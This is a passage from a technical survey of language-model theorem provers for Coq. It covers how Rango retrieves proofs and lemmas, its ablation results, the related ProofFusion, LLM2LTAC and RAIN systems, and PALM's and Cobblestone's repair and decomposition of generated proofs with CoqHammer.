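Rango searches the project for lemma statements that may help with the current goal and for complete proofs in which a similar goal came up, and gives both to its language model. Earlier provers already retrieved lemmas. ReProver, a Lean prover introduced in *LeanDojo* (2023), selects a handful of premises for each proof state and passes them to a model that writes the next tactic. Thompson and colleagues added the proofs because developers often reuse parts of one proof in another. Tactician also draws on earlier proofs, but it can only repeat their tactics word for word, whereas a language model can change details such as the lemma name in a borrowed tactic.

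Before each tactic, Rango selects proofs and lemmas, combines them with the theorem and the current proof state, and prompts the model for one tactic. Coq then runs that tactic. Rango makes a new selection each time, so the retrieved proofs change as the goal changes.

### Choosing proofs and lemmas

The proof bank holds the finished proofs that come earlier in the current file or in the project files it depends on. Rango compares the current proof state *s* with every state that occurred during each of these proofs, and scores a stored proof *P* by its best match:

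relevance(P) = max over the states s_i of P of similarity(s, s_i)

A stored proof's relevance is the highest similarity among its states. If it passes through three states with similarities of 1, 2 and 9, its relevance is 9, whereas an average would give 4. The maximum makes sense because one part of a proof can be a good guide to the next step even if the rest deals with something else.

To measure similarity, Rango uses BM25, a standard formula from text search. It treats each proof state as a document whose words are the identifiers in it, such as `memval_inject` or `v1`. Two states are similar if they share identifiers, and rare identifiers count for more than common ones. In one common version of BM25, an identifier in the current state adds the following amount to the score of a stored state:

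ln((N + 1) / (n + 0.5)) × c(k + 1) / (c + k)

Here *N* is the number of stored states, *n* is the number that contain the identifier, and *c* is how often it occurs in the state being scored. The constant *k*, often 1.2, limits how much repeated occurrences raise the score. This version assumes that all states are equally long, so it omits the full formula's correction for length.

In this example, the current state is the start of the proof of `memval_inject_compose`, the CompCert lemma about two memory rearrangements in a row. The bank holds an invented set of 1,000 states, of which 9 contain `compose_meminj`, 49 contain `memval_inject` and 499 contain the variable name `v1`. These counts give rarity weights of 4.66, 3.01 and 0.70. The table gives scores for three stored states based only on these identifiers, counting each identifier in the current state once.

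| Stored state | `compose_meminj` | `memval_inject` | `v1` | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Start of `val_inject_compose` | 4.66 (once) | 0 | 1.09 (3 times) | 5.75 |
| Start of `memval_inject_incr` | 0 | 4.13 (twice) | 1.09 (3 times) | 5.23 |
| An unrelated theorem | 0 | 0 | 1.09 (3 times) | 1.09 |

The two related theorems score about five times as high as the unrelated one, although all three contain `v1` equally often.

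The lemma bank covers the same files but contains only lemma statements. Rango ranks them against the current proof state with TF-IDF, which multiplies an identifier's count by a weight for its rarity. Neither bank includes anything from outside the project. The model must therefore have learned a standard library lemma such as `app_nil_r` in training, or get its name from a retrieved proof.

### The model and the search

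Thompson and colleagues trained Rango's language model, the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, on examples that each paired the input for one proof step with the tactic a person wrote there. They trained it to predict only the tactic, not the input. They also ran both retrievers at every step of the training proofs, so the model learned to use retrieved material of the same quality as it would receive when generating proofs.

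Rango's fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training ran for 60,000 steps with an effective batch size of 32. This comes to 1.92 million examples, slightly less than one pass through the 2.01 million proof steps in the training set.

The model can process only a limited amount of text, so each part has its own allowance.

| Part | Maximum tokens |
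|---|---:|
| Retrieved proofs | 1,024 |
| Retrieved lemmas | 512 |
| Theorem statement and proof script so far | 512 |
| Current proof state | 1,024 |
| The model's output | 128 |

Rango's complete input is at most 3,072 tokens, which leaves room for only a few proofs of ordinary length. Rango includes as many whole proofs and lemmas as fit. It cuts the other inputs from the beginning, so in a long proof it drops the theorem statement first and keeps the most recent tactics.

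Rango builds complete proofs with a simple method called rollout search. It randomly samples a tactic from the model, favoring likelier ones, and Coq runs it. If goals remain, Rango samples the next tactic. If Coq reports an error, Rango discards the whole attempt and starts again from the theorem statement. This continues until an attempt succeeds or ten minutes have passed, excluding time spent loading and compiling the file. Each proof attempt ran on one processor and one Nvidia RTX 2080, a consumer graphics card from 2018.

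Rollout search keeps nothing from a failed attempt, so long proofs can take many attempts. If the model picks a suitable tactic half the time, a proof of four tactics takes 16 attempts on average, and a proof of twelve takes 4,096. Good retrieval raises the chance of a suitable tactic at each step. If that chance rises from 50 to 70 percent, the twelve-tactic proof takes about 72 attempts on average.

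### A CompCert proof built from two others

The lemma `memval_inject_compose` is in CompCert's file `Memdata.v`. Both of its assumptions use the relation `memval_inject`, and its conclusion uses the same relation with the combined mapping, `compose_meminj f g`.

At the start, the proofs Rango retrieves include one from `Values.v`, the proof of `val_inject_compose`, which establishes the same fact for ordinary values. Later, they include the proof of `memval_inject_incr`, from earlier in `Memdata.v`. By that lemma, if a mapping relates two stored values, any extension of the mapping relates them too. The relevant parts of both proofs appear below, next to what Rango wrote.

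```
Retrieved at the start (val_inject_compose):
  intros. inv H; auto; inv H0; auto. econstructor. ...
Rango's first tactics:
  intros. inv H; inv H0; econstructor.

Retrieved later (memval_inject_incr):
  intros. inv H; econstructor. eapply val_inject_incr; eauto.
Rango's last tactics:
  auto. eapply val_inject_compose; eauto.
```

Rango takes the case analysis on both assumptions from the first proof. It leaves out the remaining lines, which do arithmetic on pointer offsets and would not work for the new lemma. It takes the ending from the second proof, which reduces the claim about stored values to one about ordinary values and then applies the lemma for ordinary values. Rango needs a different lemma for that last step, `val_inject_compose`, whose statement the lemma retriever has found by then. Rango therefore uses `val_inject_compose` both as a model for its own proof and as a premise.

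Thompson and colleagues report that neither Tactician nor Proverbot9001 could prove this lemma. Tactician could not have changed the lemma name in the tactic that applies `val_inject_incr`, and by default Proverbot9001 does not look for lemmas in other files.

### What each part contributes

To measure the effect of each part of Rango, the researchers tested altered versions on 500 randomly chosen theorems from the CoqStoq benchmark. They trained a separate model for each of the three versions that lacked one or both retrievers.

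| Version | Theorems proved | Success rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full Rango | 150 | 30.0% |
| Without retrieved lemmas | 145 | 29.0% |
| Proofs retrieved only at the start | 111 | 22.2% |
| Without retrieved proofs | 102 | 20.4% |
| Without proofs or lemmas | 93 | 18.6% |
| Best-first search, most likely tactics | 142 | 28.4% |
| Best-first search, random sampling | 125 | 25.0% |

Retrieved proofs account for most of the gain. Adding them to a model without retrieval raises the number of theorems proved from 93 to 145, while adding lemmas alone raises it only to 102. Once Rango has the proofs, the lemmas add five theorems, which could easily be due to chance. One likely reason they add so little is that a retrieved proof already names the lemmas it uses and shows how to apply them. Yang, Huang and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models are Mimetic Theorem Provers*, also found that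 retrieved proofs help more than theorems alone when language models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose.

Rango proves 111 theorems when it retrieves proofs once, using the theorem statement, which is only nine more than when it retrieves none. The proof of `memval_inject_compose` suggests why, since its ending came from a proof that Rango retrieved after the case analysis. Training could also explain part of the gap between retrieving once and retrieving at every step, if the model learned to rely on newly selected proofs.

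Best-first search, the usual method in language-model provers, keeps every partial proof it has found and extends the one the model scores highest. The researchers let it try four tactics at each step. Best-first search performed slightly worse than rollout search when it used the model's most likely tactics, and clearly worse when it sampled tactics at random and removed duplicates. Rango therefore lost nothing by using the cruder rollout search in this test, although eight theorems are too few to show that rollout search is better.

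About 290 of the 500 theorems probably come from CompCert, given its share of the benchmark. The published ablations give only totals, so it is unclear from them whether retrieved proofs matter more for a compiler than for a mathematics library.

The researchers also compared ways of measuring similarity, this time on all 10,396 benchmark theorems. Rango proved 32.0 percent with BM25, 31.7 percent when it used TF-IDF to choose proofs, and only 22.0 percent with CodeBERT. CodeBERT is a neural network with 125 million parameters that turns code into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Two proof states count as similar if their embeddings point in nearly the same direction. In principle, embeddings can be used to match texts that have the same meaning but share no words.

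Proofs retrieved by a network trained on ordinary program code did little better than no proofs at all. Without retrieved proofs, Rango proved 20.4 percent of the theorems in the smaller sample. Full Rango's success rate on that sample was two points lower than on the whole benchmark. A plausible explanation for the network's small benefit is that exact names carry much of the useful information in a Coq project. A proof state that mentions `compose_meminj` probably needs the same few lemmas as other states that mention it, and the network was not trained to give that name special weight.

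CodeBERT was not trained to retrieve similar proofs, and such training is difficult to set up. Researchers can train a lemma retriever on the lemmas that people chose in each proof, but they have no similar record of which earlier proof would have helped most at a given step.

### Retrieval compared with training on the project

A model can also learn a project's methods by training on its proofs, but CoqStoq's usual split prevents this. To measure the effect of such training, Thompson and colleagues trained new versions of Rango on a file-wise split, which randomly assigns individual files to training or testing. A model tested on one CompCert file could then have trained on many others. They compared the two kinds of training on 500 theorems excluded from both.

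| Version | Other projects only | File-wise split | Extra theorems |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full Rango | 160 | 184 | 24 |
| Without lemmas | 159 | 177 | 18 |
| Without proofs | 111 | 140 | 29 |
| Without proofs or lemmas | 89 | 127 | 38 |

Training on the project helped every version, but it helped those without retrieved proofs more. It raised the number of theorems proved by 43 percent without any retrieval and by 15 percent for full Rango. Thompson and colleagues conclude that the retrieved proofs provide much of the information that the model would otherwise have to store in its parameters. The percentages exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the version without retrieval started from a lower number. Training added 38 theorems without retrieval and 24 for full Rango, so retrieval replaced a little over a third of the benefit.

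Full Rango proved 160 theorems without training on the project, more than the 127 proved by the version that had this training but no retrieval. The file-wise split also favored the trained models, because random assignment can put later files of a project into training, including files that use the theorem under test.

Retrieval also helps a team that maintains a compiler because it stays up to date. A new proof enters the bank as soon as the developers finish it, whereas a model trained on the project needs more training whenever the definitions and lemmas change.

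### Nearby text or the whole project

Rango is designed on the assumption that a prover needs to search the whole project. Thompson and colleagues tested this with a much simpler version, Rango-PRE, which has no proof bank, lemma bank or BM25. Its only context from the project is the text directly before the theorem in the same file. They also tried Rango-Hybrid, which alternates between Rango and Rango-PRE attempts.

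| Version | CoqStoq benchmark (10,396) | Post-cutoff projects (1,171) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rango | 3,325 (32.0%) | 352 (30.1%) |
| Rango-PRE | 3,259 (31.3%) | 350 (29.9%) |
| Rango-Hybrid | 3,478 (33.5%) | 380 (32.5%) |

Rango-PRE, which pastes in the preceding lines of the file, works almost as well as the full retrieval system. It proved 66 fewer theorems on the benchmark and only two fewer on the newer projects. Files are usually organized by subject, so the proof most similar to the next one is often just above it. In `Memdata.v`, the preceding lines include the proof of `memval_inject_incr`, from which Rango took the ending of its own proof.

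This result also changes how to interpret the test in which Rango retrieved proofs only at the start. Thompson and colleagues take that test to show that retrieval at every step is critical, but Rango-PRE does well with text that it never reselects. The model seems to need a suitable proof in its input at the step where that proof is useful. Selecting new proofs at every step can provide one, as can including the neighboring proofs from the start, but a single selection based on the theorem statement apparently does so poorly.

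Bayazıt and colleagues provide independent evidence for the value of nearby text. They asked five language models for whole proofs of theorems from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems, and from hs-to-coq, a project that verifies Haskell code. Each model had one attempt and received no feedback from Coq. In some runs, the input included all the preceding lines of the file, and in others it included the statements of the lemmas and definitions that the human proof used. No retriever could guarantee input as good as the second kind, because it was taken from the human proof itself. The table gives the number of theorems that two of the models each proved.

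| Input besides the theorem | Verdi, GPT-4o | Verdi, o4-mini | hs-to-coq, GPT-4o | hs-to-coq, o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Neither | 38 | 45 | 48 | 52 |
| Statements used in the human proof | 117 | 124 | 73 | 81 |
| Preceding lines of the file | 170 | 177 | 83 | 81 |
| Both | 177 | 172 | 92 | 97 |
| Theorems attempted | 579 | 579 | 187 | 187 |

In Verdi, the preceding lines helped the models far more than a list of exactly what the proof needed, and adding the list to those lines made almost no difference. In hs-to-coq, the two inputs helped about equally, and the models did best with both. The preceding lines contain finished proofs as well as statements, so the Verdi result agrees with Rango's ablations, in which proofs mattered more than lemmas.

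Memorization could also explain the Verdi result. The models may have seen the project in training, and the preceding lines may have helped them recall it. Bayazıt and colleagues found that some of the longer proofs the models produced for Verdi were identical to the originals. Memorization is less likely to explain the Rango-PRE result, because Rango-PRE came just as close to Rango on the two post-cutoff projects.

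Some theorems do need material from elsewhere. CompCert's `swap_cmpu_bool` says that an unsigned comparison gives the same result if one exchanges the two values and reverses the direction of the comparison. Rango proved it with this script:

```
destruct x; destruct y; simpl; auto.
rewrite Int.swap_cmpu. auto.
```

The lemma `Int.swap_cmpu` comes from another file, and no earlier proof in `Values.v` uses it. Rango-PRE would have had to guess the name.

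Thompson and colleagues suggest that Rango-PRE does better when the useful material is nearby, because it shows the text in its original order, and that Rango does better when the material is farther away. The hybrid proved 153 more theorems than Rango in the same ten minutes, so the two methods must succeed on partly different theorems, which fits this explanation. Some of the gain may be unrelated to where the material is, since two separately trained models will differ in the proofs they find. A pair of Rango models trained separately on the same inputs would be a useful control.

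Most of the benefit seems to come from nearby text. The preceding lines alone raise the success rate by more than ten percentage points over a model that sees no other part of the project, and project-wide retrieval adds about two more. Rango's proof bank also includes earlier proofs from the current file, so even full Rango's results may depend largely on them. The ablations don't show how much the rest of the project contributes by itself, because none of them removes the current file from the bank.

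### Trained retrievers and other uses of earlier proofs

Later researchers found a way to train a retriever for proof states. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *ProofFusion*, judge two goals to be related if people used the same form of tactic on both. For example, the proofs that addition and multiplication are associative both apply `induction n` to these goals:

```
n + (m + p) = (n + m) + p
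n * (m * p) = (n * m) * p
```

The researchers pair each goal in their training data with a positive example, which is the goal with the same tactic form whose theorem has the most similar name. The negative examples are up to seven goals with different tactic forms, taken from the same theorem where possible. These are hard to tell apart from the first goal because they share most of its identifiers. The researchers then train CodeBERT to give the positive pair similar embeddings and to separate the negative examples.

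With training, CodeBERT outperformed BM25, reversing the result of Thompson and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the tactic for the highest-ranked goal matched the one a person had used. The rate was 1.7 percent for CodeBERT without training, 13.7 percent for BM25 and 22.6 percent for CodeBERT with training. Combining the trained network with BM25 gave only 17.8 percent. The poor result for embeddings in Rango may therefore reflect one untrained network rather than embeddings in general. But the test measures what the network was trained to do, and it counts matching tactics instead of completed proofs, so it doesn't show whether the trained retriever would improve Rango. RocqStar, another later system, also trains its retriever on Coq proofs.

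ProofFusion also uses the retrieved material to change the order in which the prover tries its tactics, rather than adding it to the prover's input. At each step, the prover proposes 20 tactics and the retriever finds 20 similar goals. ProofFusion first tries the proposed tactics whose form matches a retrieved tactic, then those of the same general type, and finally the rest. This is meant to help with rare tactics. Neural provers tend to rank common tactics such as `apply` and `rewrite` too high, because these dominate the training data, and may reach their search limit before trying a less common tactic that would work. ProofFusion turns retrieval off when a small classifier predicts that the prover can handle the theorem alone.

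Zhang and colleagues added ProofFusion to four older neural provers, none of which uses a large language model, and tested them on 10,782 CoqGym theorems.

| Prover | Proved before | Proved with ProofFusion | Newly proved | No longer proved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ASTactic | 1,316 | 1,387 | 161 | 90 |
| Tac | 1,119 | 1,227 | 247 | 139 |
| Tok | 1,169 | 1,245 | 233 | 157 |
| Passport | 1,200 | 1,272 | 189 | 117 |

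The number of theorems proved rose by 6.9 percent on average, or less than one percentage point of the whole test set. Each prover also lost between 90 and 157 theorems it had proved before, so its gains and losses were both larger than the net gain. Zhang and colleagues found that the lost theorems generally needed longer searches, in which a small change in order can lead the prover away from a proof.

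This gain is much smaller than the 47 percent Rango gained from retrieved proofs, but the tests differ in their provers, theorems and methods. ProofFusion can only reorder tactics the prover has already proposed, which probably matters a great deal. Reordering would help in the proof of `memval_inject_compose` only if `eapply val_inject_compose; eauto` were already among the 20 candidates, whereas Rango's model could write the tactic by adapting one it had just been shown.

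LLM2LTAC, a system described in *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models* (2026), applies the same idea to CoqHammer. A language model first extracts reusable tactics from existing proofs. When CoqHammer cannot prove a goal, LLM2LTAC uses BM25 to find theorems with similar text, tries the tactics extracted from their proofs, and calls CoqHammer again on the remaining goals. It searches by theorem because a tactic alone contains too little text for a useful comparison. CoqHammer cannot perform induction, so in one example LLM2LTAC finds the lemma `append_neutral_r` and applies an induction tactic from its proof, after which CoqHammer solves the resulting goals.

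All these systems choose material by a fixed rule, and Zhou and colleagues object that such a rule can leave out a lemma the proof needs. A very general lemma may share so few identifiers with the goal that it ranks below the cutoff, and the model then has to prove it again or fail. Their prover, RAIN, lets the language model search the project's files itself, including after an error shows what is missing. The objection applies most directly to lemmas. Retrieving them made little difference in Rango's ablations, though a stronger model might make better use of them. Zhou and colleagues' ablations remove RAIN's error feedback but not its file search, so they do not show how much of its success comes from finding better material.

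## PALM and Cobblestone: repairing and dividing whole proofs

Rango builds a proof one tactic at a time with a small model that its developers trained on Coq proofs. PALM and Cobblestone instead get complete proof scripts from a large general-purpose model. Most of these scripts fail as written, so both systems try to salvage the usable parts. In PALM's main test, GPT-3.5 alone proved 3.7 percent of the theorems, while PALM proved 40.4 percent with the same model.

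### What goes wrong in a generated proof

Minghai Lu, Benjamin Delaware and Tianyi Zhang of Purdue University, who built PALM, first studied how such scripts fail. In *Proof Automation with Large Language Models*, they asked GPT-3.5 for one proof of each of 579 theorems from Verdi, a framework for verified distributed systems, and sorted the 520 errors that Coq reported.

| Error | What happened | Number | Share |
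|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong theorem application | `apply` with a lemma or assumption that does not match the goal | 258 | 49.6% |
| Invalid reference | A lemma or assumption that does not exist | 79 | 15.2% |
| Incorrect rewrite | `rewrite` with an equation whose left side does not occur in the goal | 61 | 11.7% |
| Redundant introduction | `intros` with a name already in use, or with nothing left to introduce | 56 | 10.8% |
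| Tactic misuse | An unsuitable argument, such as induction on something that is not inductive | 44 | 8.5% |
| Bullet misuse | A wrong bullet, or a new bullet before the last subgoal is finished | 19 | 3.7% |
| Other | | 3 | 0.6% |

A bullet is a symbol, such as `-`, that marks where the proof of a subgoal begins.

In about half of the failures, GPT-3.5 chose a lemma or assumption that exists but does not fit the goal as it stands. The mismatch can be as small as the order of the two sides of an equation. If the assumption `H` is `m = n` and the goal is `n = m`, `apply H` fails.

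The Purdue team concluded that GPT-3.5 often gets the overall structure of a proof right, for example by choosing induction where needed, but gets the details wrong. The table supports only the claim about details, since it doesn't count the scripts with a sound structure. It also includes only the first error in each script, because Coq stops there.

### PALM's repairs

PALM's prompt contains the theorem, a selection of retrieved premises and two worked examples. It tells the model to write each tactic as a separate command and to use bullets, so that PALM can tell which tactics belong to which subgoal. PALM then runs the script in Coq, and when a tactic fails, it applies one of four fixed rules:

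- If a name does not exist, PALM tries the retrieved lemmas and current assumptions with the most similar names until one works. In one proof, it replaced `in_remove_all` with `in_remove_all_preserve`.
- If `intros` uses a name that is already taken, PALM adds an apostrophe to it. If there is nothing to introduce, it deletes the tactic.
- If the script uses the wrong bullet symbol, PALM inserts the one Coq expects.
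- If the script misuses a lemma, PALM passes that lemma to `qsimpl`, a CoqHammer tactic that looks for another way to simplify the goal with it.

When no rule helps, PALM calls CoqHammer on the current goal. If that fails, it backtracks, undoing the last tactic and calling CoqHammer on the goal before that tactic. If it gets back to the bullet where a subgoal begins and CoqHammer still fails, PALM removes the tactic that created the subgoal, along with the proofs of all the other subgoals from that tactic, and continues from the goal before it.

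The theorem `sqr_le`, which says that `a <= a * a` for every integer `a`, shows how this works. GPT-3.5's script begins with `destruct a`, which separates the cases of zero, positive and negative numbers. Its proof for zero is correct. For positive numbers it tries induction, and in the first case of that induction the tactic `ring` fails. CoqHammer cannot prove the goal at that point, nor the goal one tactic earlier. PALM has then reached a bullet, so it deletes the entire induction and calls CoqHammer on the statement for positive numbers, which CoqHammer proves from three library lemmas. The negative case also contains a faulty tactic, and CoqHammer replaces that too. The finished proof is:

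```
intros. destruct a.
- reflexivity.
- hfcrush use: Zlt_le_succ, Pos2Z.is_pos, Z.le_mul_diag_r.
- hfcrush.
```

The tactic `hfcrush` belongs to CoqHammer. Of GPT-3.5's script, only the case split and the one-word proof for zero remain.

PALM can discard correct parts of a proof. For example, if CoqHammer had failed on the positive numbers, PALM would have removed `destruct a` and with it the finished proof for zero. PALM also generates only one script with the model, and neither its rules nor CoqHammer can add an induction that the script lacks.

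### How much of PALM's success comes from CoqHammer

The Purdue team tested PALM on 10,842 theorems from CoqGym's test set, leaving out Verdi because they had used it in the error study.

| Model | Proved alone | Proved with PALM |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 689 (6.4%) | 4,614 (42.6%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 402 (3.7%) | 4,377 (40.4%) |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 386 (3.6%) | 4,155 (38.3%) |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 7 (0.1%) | 3,433 (31.7%) |

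Proverbot9001 proved 17.1 percent of the same theorems. The smallest Llama model wrote only seven correct proofs by itself, yet PALM proved three-quarters as many theorems with that model as with GPT-4o. So PALM's success depends only weakly on whether the model can write a correct proof on its own.

Backtracking matters far more to PALM than any one of its four rules. Without backtracking, PALM with GPT-3.5 proved 702 theorems instead of 4,377. Switching off a single rule reduced the total by between 128 and 283, and leaving the retrieved premises out of the prompt reduced it by 230. The team also adapted Draft, Sketch, and Prove, a method in which a model writes an outline and a hammer fills the gaps. This method fails if any gap stays open, and it proved 22.9 percent of the theorems.

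However, backtracking can continue almost to the beginning of the script, where the goal is practically the original theorem. CoqHammer must therefore be able to prove some of the theorems PALM proves without a language model's help. The Purdue team did not test CoqHammer alone, but Kasibatla and colleagues report that it proves 26.6 percent of CoqGym's test set. Their version of the set differs slightly and they allowed CoqHammer more time, so the comparison is rough. It suggests that CoqHammer alone could account for about two-thirds of PALM's successes, and that the structure from the model's script adds around 14 percentage points.

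PALM is fairly fast. It averaged 33 seconds per theorem on those it proved and 106 seconds per theorem overall, and CoqHammer took most of that time.

### Cobblestone keeps the parts that work

Cobblestone also combines whole proofs with CoqHammer, but it treats each subgoal as a separate problem and asks the model for new scripts where the old ones fail. Given a goal, it proceeds as follows:

1. It calls CoqHammer and stops if that succeeds.
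2. It asks the model for four complete scripts and runs them in Coq. If one works, it stops.
3. It runs each failed script in what Kasibatla and colleagues call fail-safe mode, which finds the parts that work and marks the rest as unfinished.
4. It starts again from step 1 on each unfinished subgoal, and puts the results together once every subgoal of one script has a proof.

All four requests contain the theorem, the proof state and the project's own definitions of the terms in it. Two also include the statements of earlier theorems from the same file. One request with these statements and one without also include an instruction to reason about the proof in words before writing the script. These variations are meant to produce different scripts.

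Fail-safe mode treats a proof as a sequence of opening tactics, followed by a subproof for each subgoal that these tactics leave. Each subproof has the same form, so it may contain smaller subproofs. The procedure is short:

```
fail_safe(opening tactics, subproofs):
  for each opening tactic:
    run it in Coq
    if it fails:
      replace it and the rest of this part with admit
      mark this part "in progress" and return
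  mark the opening tactics "correct"
  for each subproof:
    fail_safe(its opening tactics, its subproofs)
```

Because `admit` lets Coq skip a hole, an error in one subproof no longer prevents Coq from checking the next. The procedure also marks only the smallest part that contains the error. If a subproof has two cases and the second fails, Cobblestone keeps the first case and works only on the second.

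Generated scripts cause two further problems. One is an error that comes after the goal has already split but before the first bullet, as in this script from Kasibatla and colleagues:

```
Generated script          After fail-safe mode
intros.                   intros.
destruct a.               destruct a.
apply nonexistent.        - admit.
- assumption.             - admit.
- auto.
```

Here `destruct a` leaves two subgoals, and then the script tries to apply a lemma that does not exist. Fail-safe mode searches for a shorter initial part of the script that still splits the goal, keeps that part, and gives each subgoal its own hole.

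The other problem is a wrong number of bullets. Suppose a model writes two subproofs after `destruct a`, but the tactic leaves three subgoals. Fail-safe mode adds a third bullet with `admit`. If the tactic leaves only one subgoal, fail-safe mode removes the extra bullet. A subproof may still face a different case from the one it was written for. It will then usually fail, and Cobblestone will treat that case as unfinished.

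Only 43 percent of the scripts in one of the team's tests contained subproofs. When a script has none, Cobblestone can keep at most the tactics before the first error.

When Cobblestone returns to an unfinished part, it first replaces the `admit` with a call to CoqHammer. If that fails, it prompts the model for new scripts. In the experiments, it could go up to five levels deep and call the model up to five times per theorem. Each call produced four scripts, for a maximum of 20 per theorem. Cobblestone reports a theorem as proved only when no `admit` remains and Coq accepts the complete script.

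### The graph lemma again

The lemma `in_adj_exists` states that if `i` is among the neighbors of `j`, then the graph's table has an entry for `j` that contains `i`. The human proof covers both possible results of the table look-up. Cobblestone finds a different proof, which Kasibatla and colleagues show step by step.

CoqHammer fails on the lemma as a whole, so Cobblestone asks GPT-4 for scripts. One of them is:

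```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- reflexivity.
- contradiction.
```

The tactic `exists (adj g j)` proposes the neighbors of `j` as the set `v` that the lemma asks for. The tactic `split` then separates the two claims about this set:

```
Subgoal 1:  find j g = Some (adj g j)
Subgoal 2:  In i (adj g j)
```

Both subproofs are wrong, so Coq would reject the script at `reflexivity` and never reach the second bullet. Fail-safe mode keeps the first line and puts `admit` after each bullet.

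Subgoal 2 is the same as the assumption `H`, and CoqHammer proves it immediately. Subgoal 1 is harder. It is true only because of `H`: if the table had no entry for `j`, then `adj g j` would be the empty set and could not contain `i`. CoqHammer fails on it, and Cobblestone asks for another script. GPT-4 writes:

```
unfold adj, find in *. rewrite H. reflexivity.
```

The first tactic works and `rewrite H` does not, so fail-safe mode keeps `unfold adj, find in *` and puts `admit` after it. In the next recursive call, Cobblestone replaces that hole with CoqHammer. With the definitions written out, CoqHammer succeeds, and the complete proof is:

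```
intros g i j H. exists (adj g j). split.
- unfold adj, find in *. hammer.
- hammer.
```

Both of GPT-4's scripts were incorrect, but each supplied something CoqHammer had lacked. One gave the right set for `v`, and the other unfolded the definitions at the right point.

### Smaller goals for the hammer

Kasibatla and colleagues measured the effect of each part with GPT-4 as the model. They used two samples, CoqGym100 from CoqGym and Wigderson100 from coq-wigderson. Each sample has 100 theorems, so each number is both a count and a percentage.

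| Version | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full Cobblestone | 48 | 38 |
| First invocation only (4 scripts) | 44 | 31 |
| Tactic-by-tactic search with CoqHammer | 40 | 33 |
| Cobblestone without CoqHammer, plus one CoqHammer call on the theorem | 38 | 30 |
| 20 whole proofs, plus one CoqHammer call on the theorem | 37 | 31 |
| CoqHammer alone | 30 | 27 |
| Cobblestone without CoqHammer | 25 | 16 |
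| 20 whole proofs | 25 | 19 |
| Tactic-by-tactic search without CoqHammer | 11 | 8 |

Cobblestone proves about half as many theorems without CoqHammer. Calling CoqHammer once on the original theorem recovers 13 of the lost theorems in CoqGym100 and 14 in Wigderson100. Calling it on smaller goals as well recovers the remaining 10 and 8.

Dividing the proof appears to help mainly because it produces goals that CoqHammer can solve. Without CoqHammer, Cobblestone proved no more theorems than GPT-4 did by writing 20 whole proofs, and on Wigderson100 it proved three fewer.

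Deep recursion contributes less. With only its first four scripts, Cobblestone proved 44 of its 48 theorems in CoqGym100 and 31 of its 38 in Wigderson100, which Kasibatla and colleagues credit to fail-safe mode and the careful use of CoqHammer. Later invocations added four theorems in CoqGym100 and seven in Wigderson100. Kasibatla and colleagues suggest that leakage may explain the smaller gain in CoqGym100, since GPT-4's first scripts may be closer to correct for theorems it has seen in training. Cobblestone stopped after five invocations, so the test doesn't show what many more would add.

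The comparison with tactic-by-tactic search is harder to interpret because the shared limit of 20 model calls favored Cobblestone, which gets a whole script from each call instead of a single tactic. Even so, tactic-by-tactic search came within five theorems of Cobblestone on Wigderson100 when it could call CoqHammer at every step. CoqHammer added 29 theorems to that search on CoqGym100 and 25 on Wigderson100, far more than the difference between the two methods.

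The choice of model also matters. With GPT-3.5, Cobblestone proved 37 theorems in CoqGym100 and 33 in Wigderson100. With Claude 3 Opus, it proved 49 and 32. The Claude result on Wigderson100 was barely better than the 31 theorems proved by combining 20 whole proofs by Claude with one CoqHammer call.

*Guided Proof Search Using Large Language Models and Lemma Extraction in Coq* describes a related method that turns each point where a whole proof fails into a separate lemma, then tries to prove that lemma. On 724 theorems from the textbook *Software Foundations*, the method raised GPT-4's success rate from 66.4 to 79.4 percent. This is some evidence that division can help by itself, though part of the gain may come from the extra attempts. The theorems were fairly easy, since CoqHammer alone proved 78.7 percent of them.

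### Hints from human proofs

If Cobblestone often fails because the model divides the theorem badly, giving it a good division should help. Kasibatla and colleagues tested this with hints from the human proofs. They gave one version of Cobblestone the lemmas that the human proof uses, and another version those lemmas plus the opening tactics that split the goal.

| Version | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 |
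|---|---:|---:|
| No hints | 48 | 38 |
| Lemmas from the human proof | 50 | 43 |
| Lemmas and first split from the human proof | 47 | 52 |
| Proved by at least one of the three | 58 | 55 |

In Wigderson100, the human split and lemmas together added 14 theorems, twice as many as all of Cobblestone's recursion added after the first invocation. In CoqGym100 they made no real difference. The version with the split also missed six theorems in CoqGym100 and three in Wigderson100 that other versions proved, so a person's way of dividing a proof is not always best for CoqHammer and GPT-4.

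The combined figures of 58 and 55 percent come from three runs per theorem, so some of the gain may be due to the extra attempts. Three runs without hints would be a fairer comparison.

The hints are meant to stand in for an engineer working with Cobblestone, but they come from someone who has already finished the proof. An engineer with a new theorem may not know which lemmas matter, and may suggest a split that doesn't help prove it. The experiment also doesn't measure the time it takes to think of a hint. Kasibatla and colleagues say that the results do not indicate how well an interactive tool would perform, and that finding out would require user studies and tests with incomplete or mistaken hints.

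### Cost and time

On average, a Cobblestone run cost $1.25 in model fees and took 14.7 minutes.

| | CoqGym100 | Wigderson100 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cost per theorem attempted | $1.46 | $1.03 |
| Time per theorem attempted | 15.3 minutes | 14.2 minutes |
| Cost per successful run | $0.23 | $0.15 |
| Time per successful run | 2.5 minutes | 3.7 minutes |

Successful runs are cheap, and more than 90 percent of the money went on theorems that Cobblestone failed to prove. With failures included, each proof cost about $3.04 in CoqGym100 and $2.71 in Wigderson100. A lower time limit would save much of this money and lose few proofs.

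These costs also limited the tests. Model fees for the whole study exceeded $8,000 for only 400 theorems. At $1.25 per theorem, a single run over CompCert's 6,091 theorems in CoqStoq would cost about $7,600. Neither the PALM nor the Cobblestone study reports a result for CompCert.

### Planning for the hammer

Cobblestone can divide a proof only where a tactic splits the goal. *Planning to Hammer* introduces Quarry, a prover that has the model invent new lemmas instead. Quarry's developers, at Nanjing University and ETH Zurich, designed it so that the model breaks a theorem into statements that CoqHammer can prove.

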